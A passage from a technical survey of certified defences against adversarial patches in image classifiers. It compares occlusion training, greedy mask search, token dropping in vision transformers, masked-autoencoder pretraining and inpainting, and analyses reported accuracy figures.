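Saxena and colleagues applied occlusion training to road signs, where the normally trained classifiers certified almost nothing. For each training image, they drew two masks from the defence's set of 36. They drew one from the whole set, and half of the time they drew the other from only the 16 masks nearest the centre. Otherwise, it also came from the whole set. Every image therefore had two masks, or one if the same mask was drawn twice. They also varied the brightness at random and, for the smaller network, shifted images by up to two pixels, but made no other changes.

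The smaller network had five convolutional layers and 0.73 million weights, and was trained from scratch on 32×32 images for 40 passes over the data. The other was a ResNet-50 with 23.6 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 128×128 images for 30 passes. The patch covered 2.4% of the image in both cases. Saxena and colleagues trained each network once normally and once with masks, then ran PatchCleanser on the same 2,000 test images.

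| | Small network, normal training | Small network, masked training | ResNet-50, normal training | ResNet-50, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 97.9% | 97.3% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Clean accuracy, PatchCleanser (never raises an alarm) | 93.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified accuracy, two-mask test | 1.7% | 53.5% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy under a test attack, no defence | 76.1% | 70.0% | 76.6% | 80.7% |
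| Accuracy under a test attack, PatchCleanser | 72.8% | 80.9% | 74.6% | 85.7% |

Certified accuracy rose by 52 points for the small network and 55 for ResNet-50, while clean accuracy with the defence running fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

With normal training, the small network's error under the worst central mask was 59%, so its one-mask certified accuracy was at most about 41%. After masked training, its one-mask certified accuracy was at least 53.5%, the two-mask figure. If both measurements apply to the same test images, masked training also raised the small network's one-mask certified accuracy by at least 12 points.

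Under the plain one-mask rule, clean accuracy, counting alarms as errors, would have risen by the same amount. The small loss of clean accuracy in the table is particular to PatchCleanser. With normal training, it still labelled 93.8% of clean images correctly, because a majority vote can outweigh wrong predictions from a few masks. A detection defence would have raised an alarm on many of those images.

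The attack results are weaker evidence than the certificates. For each image, the researchers optimised a patch for 100 steps at one random position, targeting the undefended network rather than the defence. An attacker who targets the defence could do better, so only the certified accuracy gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack. The attacks did still show that, with normal training, PatchCleanser made both networks slightly less accurate under attack than they were with no defence, which Saxena and colleagues attribute to errors on the masked images.

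The study shows that a classifier for road signs needs some form of occlusion training, but not that the defence's own masks are the right form. Its baseline, labelled "original PatchCleanser", is a normally trained network, whereas Xiang and colleagues used Cutout by default. Cutout took ResNet from 0.9% to 65.3% on SVHN, where the class also depends on one central symbol, and on other datasets freely placed squares did about as well as the defence's own masks. Standard Cutout might therefore have produced most of the gain on road signs as well. But its 128×128 squares may be too large for signs that differ only in a few digits. A run with PatchCleanser's usual Cutout training would have settled this.

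The effect of the bias towards the centre is also unknown, because the researchers never trained without it. The bias is fairly mild. With it, at least one of the four worst masks appears in about 27% of training images, compared with 21% if both masks were drawn from the whole set.

Testing on 2,000 of the 12,630 available images gives a margin of error of about two points on a certified accuracy of 60%, which is negligible next to gains of more than 50 points. The single training run per setting is a bigger concern for the small differences. The 0.6-point loss of clean accuracy amounts to 12 images and could easily change sign in another run.

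The study also does not show whether masked training solved the problem that motivated it. The small network certified no speed-limit signs after normal training, and Saxena and colleagues do not report how many were certifiable after masked training. The other signs make up 67% of the test images, so either network could have reached its new certified accuracy without certifying any speed-limit signs.

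## Training on the masks that hurt the classifier most

Classifiers trained on randomly masked images still fail in two ways. In some images, a pair of masks hides the whole object, so no classifier can reliably identify it. In others, the network is wrong even though plenty of the object is still visible. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, a 2023 paper by Aniruddha Saha and colleagues, addresses the second kind of failure. These failures are worth fixing because the network can learn from the visible parts of the object, and because a single failure is enough to prevent an image from being certified.

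Training on random masks is a slow way to fix a classifier's errors on masked images. Suppose a network gets an image wrong under exactly one pair of different masks out of PatchCleanser's 36. If training draws two masks from that set at random, that pair comes up about once in 650 viewings of the image. The chance of it coming up even once in ten passes over the data is about 1.5%. The network may still learn the right answer from similar pairs, but random sampling doesn't favor the pair that causes the error.

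### Minimising the loss on the worst pair

Saha and colleagues replace the random pair with the worst-case mask, meaning the pair that gives the classifier its highest loss on the image. Ideally, the network would minimise the average over training images of

max over m₀, m₁ in M of −log p(y | x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁).

This objective is much closer to the certificate than the average loss over random masks. If the classifier gives a wrong label under some pair, another class has at least as much probability as the true one. The true class then has at most 1/2, and the loss under that pair is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Every uncertified image therefore has a worst-pair loss of at least 0.69, which gives

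share of images not certified ≤ (average worst-pair loss) / log 2.

For example, an average worst-pair loss of 0.14 would guarantee a two-mask certified accuracy of about 80% on the images where it was measured. The average loss over all 666 combinations gives a similar bound that is 666 times weaker, because a single pair could account for all of an image's loss. That average would have to fall to about 0.0002 to guarantee the same accuracy.

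This method is structured like adversarial training, a standard defence against attacks that change every pixel slightly. Each step of adversarial training searches for the small change that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the changed image. That search covers a continuous space, so it can miss the worst change, and a better attack may be found later. This method's search covers a finite list of the defender's own masks, so checking them all finds the true maximum. Training uses no simulated attacks. Protection against patches comes from the masking proof, so a poor search during training can lower the number of certified images but cannot make a certificate false.

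### Searching for the pair

Checking every pair of masks is the exact way to find the pair that hurts the classifier most on an image. PatchCleanser's recipe gives a covering set of 36 masks, which make 666 combinations, or a set of nine larger masks, which make 45. Each combination needs its own forward pass, a run of the network without a weight update. With 36 masks, ImageNet's 1.3 million training images need about 870 million forward passes each time training goes through the data. The search also has to be repeated during training, because the masks that hurt a network most change as it learns.

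Saliency-guided masking is meant to avoid the search. A saliency map scores each pixel by how strongly the network's output depends on it, usually using the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. The masks then cover the highest-scoring regions. This adds roughly one forward and one backward pass per image.

Greedy Cutout, the method that Saha and colleagues recommend, searches in two rounds:

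1. Try each mask on its own and keep the one with the highest loss.
2. Leave that mask in place, add each of the others in turn, and keep the pair with the highest loss.

This takes 9 + 8 = 17 forward passes with nine masks and 36 + 35 = 71 with 36.

In an invented example using the nine-mask set, a photograph shows a beagle on grass. In the first round, the mask over the head gives a loss of 1.2, the one over the hindquarters gives 0.4, and each of the others gives less than 0.3, so the search keeps the head mask. In the second round, adding a mask over the grass leaves the loss near 1.2, while adding one over the body raises it to 2.6. The network then trains on a copy with the head and body blanked, still labelled "beagle", and can lower its loss only by learning from the legs and tail. After it does, the same two masks give a lower loss, and the next search may pick a different pair.

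The greedy pair is not always the worst one. Suppose a picture shows two beagles facing each other, one on the left and one on the right. A mask over the middle hides both heads, so the search picks it first. Adding a left or right mask then hides the rest of one dog but leaves the other's body visible. The worst pair is left plus right, which hides both dogs completely, but the search never tries it because neither mask was the most harmful alone. The loss on a greedy pair can therefore be lower than the true maximum, so the bound above no longer strictly applies to it.

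The two-size version of Greedy Cutout searches the large masks first and then the smaller masks inside the promising ones. It takes about 26 passes because it skips small masks in the rest of the image.

The table converts these counts into rough training times, assuming that a backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes. An ordinary training step, with one of each, then takes about as long as three forward passes.

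| Search | Forward passes per image | Approximate cost of a training step, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair, 9 masks | 45 | 16 times |
| Every pair, 36 masks | 666 | 220 times |
| Greedy, 9 masks | 17 | 7 times |
| Greedy, 36 masks | 71 | 25 times |
| Greedy, two sizes | about 26 | 10 times |

Even the fastest search makes training take several times as much computation, whereas random Cutout adds almost none. The search runs only during training, so the defence is no slower afterwards.

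### What the search gains

Saha and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet with a ResNet, a patch covering 3% of the image and PatchCleanser's 36 masks. All figures are certified accuracy for recovery under the two-mask test.

| How training chose the two masks | Certified accuracy, two-mask test |
|---|---|
| Freely placed random squares (ordinary Cutout) | 50.9% |
| Random pairs of the defence's own masks | 50.3% |
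| Saliency-guided | 51.1% |
| Greedy, two sizes | 56.6% |
| Greedy, 36 masks | 57.6% |

As the previous section showed, training on the defence's own masks gains nothing by itself, so the 6.7-point improvement came from choosing masks by their loss. The two-size search kept 5.7 of those points with well under half the training computation, so it looks like the better choice for anyone short of computing time.

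Choosing masks by saliency gave almost no improvement. One likely reason is that a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, while a mask removes thousands of pixels at once. A high saliency score is also a poor guide to whether the network can classify the image without that region. A dog's face may have the highest score, but if the network can still recognize the dog by its coat, masking the face teaches it little. DeVries and Taylor also saw little gain when they placed their square masks over the most strongly activated regions.

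Greedy Cutout also helped a vision transformer. With the same patch and 36 masks, the model's certified accuracy under the two-mask test rose from 58.1% with ordinary Cutout to 62.3% with Greedy Cutout. With the nine larger masks, it rose from 52.5% to 57.7%. Accuracy is lower with nine masks because each one hides more of the image, but the gain is similar.

These gains are probably too large to be luck. For the same patch size, *CertMask* lists PatchCleanser's original results with ordinary Cutout as 50.0% for ResNet and 59.0% for the vision transformer. Both are within a point of the baselines here, even though different people trained the networks. So on ImageNet, retraining with the same recipe changes the result by about one point, while greedy search raises it by four to seven.

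Greedy training lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.1 points with PatchCleanser running, which never raises an alarm. This is possibly because the network trains on few mostly intact images, which DeVries and Taylor found important for accuracy on whole pictures. On 50,000 validation images, the largest loss is about 550 more mistakes on clean images, while the ResNet's gain is about 3,350 more certified images.

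### Why training on large masks can carry over to small ones

A defender may want to change the mask set after training, for instance to more and smaller masks when faster hardware becomes available. For a 3% patch on a 224-pixel image, the nine large masks are 100 pixels wide and start at pixels 0, 62 and 124 along each side. The 36 small masks are 69 pixels wide and start at 0, 31, 62, 93, 124 and 155. Along each side, the small masks that start at 0 and 31 end by pixel 100, so they lie inside the first large mask, and the others lie inside the second and third in the same way. Every small mask therefore lies inside a large one, and each of the 666 combinations of small masks lies inside one of the 45 combinations of large ones. This is also true, to within two pixels, of the 64×64 masks that PatchCleanser uses against a 2% patch.

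A network that answers correctly under all 45 large combinations can therefore classify the image without the parts that any one small combination hides. It may still be wrong under a small combination, because a classifier can change its answer when more of the picture becomes visible, for example if a newly exposed fence suggests another class. But such reversals should be much rarer than errors from hiding more, so training with nine masks is a reasonable way to prepare for testing with 36, and the search takes a quarter of the computation.

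### When the worst mask hides the whole object

Large masks are more likely to hide everything useful. Two 100×100 masks can cover 40% of the image, against 19% for two 69×69 masks. Random masks occasionally hide the entire object, but the greedy search does so more often. It selects masks with high loss, and a pair that hides the entire object usually has the highest loss.

When a mask hides the part of an image that determines its label, the label is close to noise. For example, if a mask hides the digits of a speed-limit sign that is equally likely to read 30 or 80, the network's average loss can't fall below log 2, however long it trains, so these images keep affecting the weights. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the true class's score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. An image with nothing useful left in view might have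 p = 0.01 and a gradient of magnitude 0.99, while one the network has nearly learned, with p = 0.9, has a gradient of magnitude 0.1. A modest number of images that can't be classified can therefore make up a large part of the training signal.

When a mask hides the object, the network can still lower its loss by learning which backgrounds go with which labels, whether those associations are legitimate context or a shortcut.

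The ImageNet results show that the useful copies outweigh the hopeless ones on that dataset. The balance is probably less favourable on SVHN, where one digit in the middle of the picture decides the label. Two of the 69×69 masks, one above the other, blank a strip 69 pixels wide and 131 pixels tall, which is more than half the height of the image and enough to remove most of a narrow digit. CIFAR-100 has many similar classes, so a mask can leave most of an animal in view and still hide what distinguishes it from a similar species. Even with random masks, ResNet certified far fewer images on SVHN and CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

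Dropping images whose worst-pair loss stays high would remove those that no network can certify because the masks leave no visible evidence. It would also remove hard images that the network could eventually learn, since the loss does not separate the two, and these hard images are the ones the method exists for. Mixing greedy pairs with random ones would be a more cautious way to limit the damage.

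### A test on photographs with several objects

The clearest independent test of the recipe comes from *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025), which extends PatchCleanser to the harder task of listing every kind of object in a photograph. It treats each of the 80 classes in the MS-COCO dataset as a separate yes-or-no question and runs the two-mask defence on each. The paper reports average precision (AP), which summarises how well a classifier finds the objects that are present without reporting ones that are not. Certified AP is a lower bound on AP under any patch of the assumed size, here 2% of the image.

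They fine-tuned a vision transformer for only five passes over the training images, since longer training led to overfitting. They compared Greedy Cutout with random Cutout and with no occlusion training, and left out the two-size version because they had difficulty splitting the large masks into smaller ones. They ran the greedy search with the network in evaluation mode. In training mode, some networks rescale their activations using statistics from the current batch of images, and the many masked copies could distort those statistics.

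| Fine-tuning | AP on clean images, no defence | AP on clean images, defence running with 36 masks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 83.8 |
| Random Cutout | 90.9 | 85.0 |
| Greedy Cutout, 36 masks | 91.1 | 85.3 |
| Greedy Cutout, 9 masks | 90.9 | 85.3 |

On clean images, the choice of training masks made little difference. The network trained with nine masks did as well under the 36-mask defence as the one trained with all 36, which supports the argument from geometry, at least for clean performance. Greedy training also did not lower the defended clean AP compared with random Cutout, whereas on ImageNet it caused a small drop.

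The effects on certified AP were larger. Occlusion training of any kind raised it by 6 to 7 points, and Greedy Cutout scored almost one point higher than random Cutout. Jacob and colleagues used the 36-mask greedy version for their main results, which reached a certified AP of 41.8. A tighter calculation, which uses the fact that a single patch cannot be in two places at once, raised this to 44.9.

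An advantage of one point is small next to the four to seven points on ImageNet, although AP and accuracy are different scales. Object size may partly explain the difference. Jacob and colleagues note that many MS-COCO objects are small relative to the image, which they suggest compounds the defence's sensitivity to occlusion. If a mask can hide such an object completely, the network can learn little from that object's worst mask. The mask search also matches the certificate less well here. It picks one pair of masks per image using the combined loss over all 80 classes, while the certificate checks each class separately. A pair that hides a dog may not test whether the network can still recognise a bicycle in the same image.

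### What this means for one-mask detection

These certified accuracies are all for recovery under the two-mask test. With the same masks, one-mask certified accuracy must be at least as high, so a detector for a 3% patch on ImageNet would certify at least 57.6% of images with the greedily trained ResNet and at least 62.3% with the vision transformer. The size of the improvement does not carry over this way, because one-mask accuracy starts higher and has less room to improve.

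The gain from greedy training under the one-mask test can still be roughly estimated. With ordinary Cutout, the vision transformer's clean accuracy under PatchCleanser was about 84%, and its two-mask certified accuracy for a 3% patch was 58.1%. Greedy training closed 4.2 points of that 26-point gap, or about a sixth. Under the one-mask test for a 2% patch, Xiang and colleagues certified up to 74.3%, about 10 points below clean accuracy. Closing a sixth of that gap would add one to two points. The true gain could easily be two or three times this, because a network's remaining one-mask errors may be easier to fix than its two-mask ones.

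The small loss of clean accuracy matters less for detection because, under the plain one-mask rule, clean accuracy rises with certified accuracy when alarms are counted as errors.

Detection also makes the search easier. The first round of Greedy Cutout tries each mask on its own, so it finds the exact worst case for a one-mask defence in nine or 36 passes, without a second round. The bound from the start of this section then applies to one-mask certified accuracy. Each training copy also hides half as much of the image, so fewer copies are impossible to classify. Someone building a detector should probably try the one-mask version first, though it might be weaker, since training on larger masks than the certificate needs has sometimes helped.

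*CertMask* gives partial evidence about the one-mask case, although its classifiers were trained with ordinary Cutout, not Greedy Cutout. It applies a single round of small masks, placed so that exactly k of them cover any possible patch, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If the predictions disagree and some label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, the paper reports 75.5% certified accuracy with a vision transformer, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser and 64.9% for the two-size version of Greedy Cutout. The preprint by Saha and colleagues gives 63.1% for that version of Greedy Cutout.

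This comparison is weak evidence about training, because the two older figures come from the two-mask test. The 75.5% appears to be the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every mask when masks are applied one at a time. For a 3% patch, repeating the same masks six times gave the same result as using them once, 78.6%, while using six times as many masks at different positions lowered it to 74.0%. This would be expected if each new mask position is another chance to fail. On this reading, the 75.5% is close to the comparable figure of 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues obtained for one-mask detection, also with Cutout training.

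The figure also does not establish recovery. The theorems in *CertMask* show how many masks it takes to cover every patch position k times, but not that the voting rule returns the right label. By the paper's formula, the 2% setting needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Suppose the classifier predicts the correct label under every mask on the clean image, and the attacker then adds a patch that six masks cover. Those six predictions stay correct. If the patch changes 1,169 of the other 1,170 predictions to the same wrong label, the correct label appears seven times. No label appears exactly six times, so the defence returns the majority label, which is wrong. Under the plain one-mask rule, the same disagreement would raise an alarm, so images whose masked predictions are all correct when clean do have certified detection.

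## Removing image tokens and pretraining on masked images

Occlusion training teaches a network to handle images in which the defence has covered a square region. Part of the difficulty is that setting pixels to grey or black removes information but also adds a large flat shape with sharp edges, which a convolutional network processes like any other part of the image. With a vision transformer, the defence can leave the region out of the input instead. The transformer can also start from pretraining in which it processed only fragments of images.

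### How painted squares bias predictions

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed 16×16 squares from ImageNet photographs, one after another, and recorded how the predictions changed. They painted the squares black for a ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They trained both networks with only random crops and flips, so neither had learned from blanked images.

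As more squares were blacked out, the ResNet increasingly predicted a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". When parts of a flatworm were blacked out, the ResNet predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing, while the transformer predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug".

Lost evidence can't explain all of this, because the ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones, while the transformer's stayed close in meaning.

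Filling the squares with the dataset's average colour, a single random colour or random noise gave much the same result. Blurring them reduced the bias, but a certified defence can't use blur. Blurred pixels still depend on the original ones, so a patch could influence the prediction even when the mask covers it.

The crossword example probably overstates the problem for patch detection, because a detection defence covers about 8% of the image with one block, not dozens of scattered black squares that look like a crossword. The bias persisted when Jain and colleagues used larger squares, up to 56×56 pixels. It was weaker at the largest sizes, but even a weak bias can prevent an image from being certified.

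They also retrained both networks with half of the squares removed from the training images. The ResNet's answers became much more stable, but the transformer's behaviour barely changed. This fits the PatchCleanser results on ImageNet, where Cutout raised two-mask certified accuracy far more for ResNet than for the vision transformer. A transformer probably has to learn mostly to use other evidence, while a convolutional network also has to learn to ignore the paint.

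Only part of the transformer's advantage comes from dropping tokens. When Jain and colleagues painted black squares on the transformer's images too, it was still much less biased than the ResNet. Dropping the tokens reduced the bias further.

### How PatchCensor removes tokens

A vision transformer converts each 16×16 square into a list of numbers, adds a code for the square's position, and passes the resulting tokens through layers of attention. An extra token, the class token, gathers information from the others, and the network reads the label from it. In each layer, token i takes a weighted average of the tokens' contents, in which token j has the weight

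aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ).

Here sᵢⱼ measures how relevant token j is to token i. To remove a token, the defence leaves it out of every sum and puts nothing in its place. The weights of the remaining tokens still add up to 1. Since tokens exchange information only through attention, dropping the token before the first layer gives the same label and also saves computation.

When the defence removes tokens instead of blanking pixels, the detection proof requires each remaining token to depend only on its own square of pixels. Some transformers first pass the image through convolutions, so a token also contains information from neighbouring squares. With such a network, the defence would have to drop a wider margin of tokens or go back to blanking pixels.

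PatchCensor, the defence by Huang and colleagues, applies this to the one-mask test:

1. Work out how many tokens a patch can touch. The worst case is a patch that starts on the last pixel column of a token. For a patch p pixels wide and tokens t pixels wide, the other p − 1 columns spread over the next ⌈(p − 1)/t⌉ tokens, so the patch touches at most ⌈(p − 1)/t⌉ + 1 tokens along each side. A 32-pixel patch touches at most three.
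2. Slide a square of that many tokens over the grid, one token at a time. A 3×3 square has 14 − 3 + 1 = 12 positions along each side of a 14×14 grid, or 144 in all.
3. Run the transformer once on the whole image and once for each position, with the tokens in the square removed, and check that all 145 predictions agree.

Li and colleagues use the formula in step 1. Huang and colleagues use ⌈p/t⌉ + 1, which is slightly looser but gives the same answer for a 32-pixel patch.

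Each PatchCensor mask hides 48×48 pixels, or 4.6% of the image. PatchCleanser moves its masks in steps of 33 pixels instead of 16, so each mask must hide more of the image, 8.2%, to cover the same patch. With 36 masks, it runs the network a quarter as often as PatchCensor. Huang and colleagues also tried a transformer with 32×32 tokens. By their formula, a 32-pixel patch touches 2×2 of these tokens, which gives 36 masks of 64×64 pixels, the same number and size as PatchCleanser's. On 1,000 ImageNet images, certified accuracy under the one-mask test was similar to that of the network with smaller tokens, and the defence ran much faster.

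Certified accuracy falls in steps as the assumed patch grows, because the mask grows by whole tokens. A 3×3 mask covers every patch up to 33 pixels wide, and a 34-pixel patch needs a 4×4 mask. Li and colleagues report 74.6% one-mask certified accuracy on ImageNet for both 24- and 32-pixel patches, and 70.9% for 40-pixel patches.

### Fine-tuning with tokens removed

PatchCensor needs no occlusion training, but Huang and colleagues tested whether it would help. They fine-tuned their transformer on images with randomly dropped tokens for seven patch sizes, from 0.5% to 25% of the image, matching the dropped area to the patch size each time.

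On ImageNet, fine-tuning raised one-mask certified accuracy by 1.7 points for the smallest patch, 2.2 points for a 2% patch and 8.5 points for a 25% patch. The table gives some results on the other datasets. Food-101 has photographs of 101 dishes.

| Largest patch, share of image | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94.6% → 95.7% | 70.3% → 83.1% | 77.1% → 72.6% |
| 2.0% | 90.1% → 92.8% | 40.9% → 70.3% | 72.3% → 67.6% |
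| 8.2% | 76.2% → 82.9% | 18.4% → 49.3% | 60.0% → 58.7% |
| 25.0% | 48.5% → 55.9% | 6.7% → 28.3% | 36.6% → 42.3% |

*Certified accuracy for one-mask detection, without and with fine-tuning on dropped tokens*

The benefit generally grows with patch size because larger masks make images less like those in ordinary training. For a patch covering 25% of the image, each mask removes 8×8 of the 196 tokens, or about a third of the image.

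Road signs gained the most, between 13 and 35 points depending on patch size, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the signs filling most of the frame. Fine-tuning also cut the share of clean signs that raised an alarm from 59% to 29% for a 2% patch. The improvement is more certain than the exact accuracy levels, because the paper's tables disagree. For a 2% patch, the main results table gives 83.7% certified accuracy on GTSRB after fine-tuning, while the detailed table gives the 70.3% shown here. Zhou and colleagues noticed the conflict and used the lower figure.

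On Food-101, fine-tuning made the defence worse against small patches. After fine-tuning for a 2% patch, clean accuracy, ignoring alarms, fell from 86.5% to 83.4%, and certified accuracy fell by 4.7 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit the transformer. Against the largest patches, the benefit of training with missing tokens outweighed the loss. On ImageNet, clean accuracy rose by almost a point. Someone using PatchCensor against small patches should therefore compare the fine-tuned network with the original before replacing it.

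Fine-tuning is also somewhat less convenient. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate network for each patch size, whereas an untuned network can defend against any size if the defender changes the masks. A ResNet-50 depended on fine-tuning far more than the transformer did.

### Masked autoencoders

A masked autoencoder gets its practice with missing tokens much earlier, before it learns any labels. For each training image, the method typically removes a random three quarters of the tokens. One transformer, the encoder, processes only the 49 tokens that remain. A second and smaller transformer, the decoder, receives the encoder's output along with placeholders for the missing positions, and predicts the missing pixels. Training minimises the average squared error over the set R of removed tokens,

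(1/|R|) Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖², summed over i in R,

where xᵢ holds the true pixels of token i and x̂ᵢ the predicted ones. Developers then discard the decoder and train the encoder to classify labelled images with all of their tokens present.

Pretraining on masked images should help certified detection because the encoder has already worked with far less of each image than the defence leaves it, which is 187 of the 196 tokens under a 3×3 mask. To fill in a missing leg or wheel, the network also has to learn how the parts of an object go together, and it can use this knowledge when a mask hides one of them.

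Pretraining on masked images could also turn out to help only a little. The network is then trained on labels with whole images, so it may lose some of its tolerance to missing tokens. Predicting pixels is a different task from telling a beagle from a foxhound. Pretraining also removes scattered tokens, so a missing square often has visible neighbours to copy from, while the defence removes one solid block.

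### What better pretraining gains

ViP, the defence by Li and colleagues, uses PatchCensor's masks with better pretrained networks. They compared three vision transformers of the same size (ViT-B) on ImageNet, none of them fine-tuned for the defence. The first was the plain transformer, with results taken from earlier work by Huang and Li. The second was DeiT, which has the same architecture but was trained with much heavier data augmentation, and the third was an MAE. The table also includes the plain transformer that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on dropped tokens.

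| Tokens in each mask | Widest patch covered | Plain ViT | Plain ViT, fine-tuned on dropped tokens | DeiT | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 17 pixels | 72.0% | 73.7% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| 3×3 | 33 pixels | 67.2% | 69.4% | 71.4% | 74.6% |
| 4×4 | 49 pixels | 61.9% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| 6×6 | 81 pixels | 50.5% | 55.4% | 58.6% | 62.9% |
| 8×8 | 113 pixels | 37.1% | 45.6% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

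*Certified accuracy for one-mask detection on ImageNet*

MAE certified 7.4 points more than the plain transformer with 3×3 masks and 16.3 points more with 8×8 masks. DeiT, which had no reconstruction pretraining, achieved more than half of each gain. Its clean accuracy, ignoring alarms, was 81.9%, almost the same as the plain transformer's 81.8%, so it was no better at recognising whole images. Li and colleagues credit the data augmentation. DeiT's standard recipe includes random erasing, so DeiT had trained on images with blanked regions, though not ones chosen for certification.

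MAE's certified accuracy is 3.2 points higher than DeiT's with 3×3 masks, partly because MAE is a better classifier in general. Its clean accuracy was 83.7%, 1.8 points higher than DeiT's. The loss from clean to certified accuracy was 9.1 points for MAE and 10.5 for DeiT, so MAE's predictions were only slightly more stable under these masks. With 8×8 masks, the losses were 30.3 and 33.5 points. The networks also trained on labels differently, so the experiment can't show how much the reconstruction task contributed.

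Both DeiT and MAE beat the fine-tuned plain transformer at every patch size. On ImageNet, starting from a better network helped more than fine-tuning a plain one with tokens dropped.

Combining the two might do better still. Li and colleagues expect fine-tuning to help, but they did not try it for detection. They did try it for recovery, where the network classifies many copies of the image, each showing only a narrow vertical band, and the defence takes a majority vote. After 30 passes of fine-tuning on such bands, DeiT certified recovery from a 32×32 patch on 38.3% of ImageNet images, and MAE on 40.3%. MAE led by only two points, even though pretraining on fragments should help most when most of the image is hidden. Occlusion training may therefore replace part of the benefit of MAE pretraining, but certified recovery by voting is a different measure from the one-mask test.

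The gains were largest when ViP removed the largest part of the image. To certify detection of two separate patches, each up to 17 pixels wide, it removes a window of 9×9 tokens, or 41% of the image. One-window certified accuracy was 22.2% for the plain transformer, 35.5% for DeiT and 42.0% for MAE.

A network that tolerates large masks also lets the defender use fewer of them. Li and colleagues replaced the square masks with bands that run the full height of the image. Against a patch that touches 3×3 tokens, this takes 12 masks, each hiding 21% of the image, instead of 144 square ones. One-mask certified accuracy with MAE fell from 74.6% to 70.6%, still above the plain transformer's 67.2% with 144 square masks. For the smallest patch size, the time per image fell from 0.92 to 0.11 seconds.

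### What "zero-shot" means here

Li and colleagues call their detection results zero-shot, a term that Huang and Li also used in the title of a 2021 preprint. Here it refers only to the certification, meaning that nobody trained the networks any further for the masks that the defence applies. The term usually describes a classifier that recognises classes for which it had no labelled examples, but all of the networks in these experiments had trained on labelled ImageNet images and were tested on the same 1,000 classes.

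Li and colleagues also stress that they did not train on any adversarial patches. Cutout and Greedy Cutout do not either, so the zero-shot results differ in that the model gets no extra occlusion training.

### Other datasets and newer networks

MAE does not always have an advantage. Zhou and colleagues compared an MAE with a plain transformer on three datasets, using painted masks instead of token removal. The table gives certified accuracy under the one-mask test for a 16-pixel patch.

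| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ignoring alarms: plain ViT / MAE | Certified accuracy: plain ViT / MAE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.7% / 82.5% | 68.9% / 71.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.3% / 90.2% | 81.7% / 78.8% |
| GTSRB | 98.8% / 97.5% | 59.1% / 82.2% |

On CIFAR-100, the plain transformer was better on both measures. On road signs, MAE was slightly worse at recognising whole images but certified 23 points more. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a network for this defence, and it is worth testing networks with the actual masks.

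The same study allows a rough comparison of painting and dropping. For a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, the one-mask certified accuracy that Zhou and colleagues reached with an MAE and 36 painted masks was 5.3 points below ViP's with an MAE and dropped tokens. Some of that difference arose because ViP's masks were smaller, 48×48 pixels against 64×64, and its network was 1.2 points more accurate on clean images. Painting and dropping the same tokens in the same network would show how much painting lowers certified accuracy.

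Recent defences still use these two kinds of network. Zhou and colleagues used MAE as their default in 2025, and *MRCert*, from 2026, uses a vision transformer as its base model. Newer self-supervised transformers, which also learn from unlabelled images, may do better, but the results on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB suggest that we shouldn't assume this from their clean accuracy.

### Filling the blank before classifying

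The defence can also fill the masked area with plausible content with the help of an inpainting network, which learns to complete pictures with holes in them. Demasked Smoothing, by Yatsura and colleagues, does this for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. It masks part of the image, inpaints the hole and passes the completed picture to an ordinary segmentation network, which needs no retraining because it only receives complete images. Zhou and colleagues class the method as an application of the one-mask agreement rule.

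The same idea works for classification, and the same proof applies. Let g be the inpainting network, so the prediction under mask m is f(g(x ⊙ m)). If m covers the patch, the masked image is the same with and without the attack, so g produces the same completed image and f the same label. This requires g to use only the visible pixels and to always give the same output for the same input. Many inpainting networks start from random noise, which the defence must fix in advance.

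If a mask leaves the patch visible, the attacker may be able to influence what g paints. The guarantee still holds because it already allows the attacker to control the predictions under such masks.

Inpainting can't restore evidence the mask has removed, so the lower limit on the error under each mask still applies. If a mask hides the digits of a speed-limit sign, the inpainting network has to predict them, and a clean picture of the wrong number may be more misleading than a grey square. Zhou and colleagues found two main kinds of images that their own defence could not certify even at a strict setting. In some, the mask covered one of two objects and the classifier named the other. In the rest, the mask changed what a single object appeared to be. Inpainting might help with the second kind if the visible part of the object shows enough to infer the rest. It would do little for the first,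 since a good fill would leave the other object as the only subject of the picture.

Inpainting also adds computation, because the defence has to inpaint 36 or 144 masked copies of each image, and inpainting is often slower than classification. Occlusion training happens once and adds no computation afterwards, so it usually takes less in total for a network that will classify many images. Inpainting makes more sense when the defender can't retrain the network, for example because someone else runs it or because the training data is no longer available.

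## Convolutional networks and vision transformers compared

Vision transformers have certified more images than convolutional networks in almost every comparison, so recent defences such as *MRCert* are usually built on one. But the transformers were often larger, and their pretraining differed. In the fairest comparison available for one-mask detection of a 2% patch on ImageNet, the transformer was five or six points ahead of a ResNet, and some of that lead probably comes from pretraining.

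### Accuracy with most of the image missing

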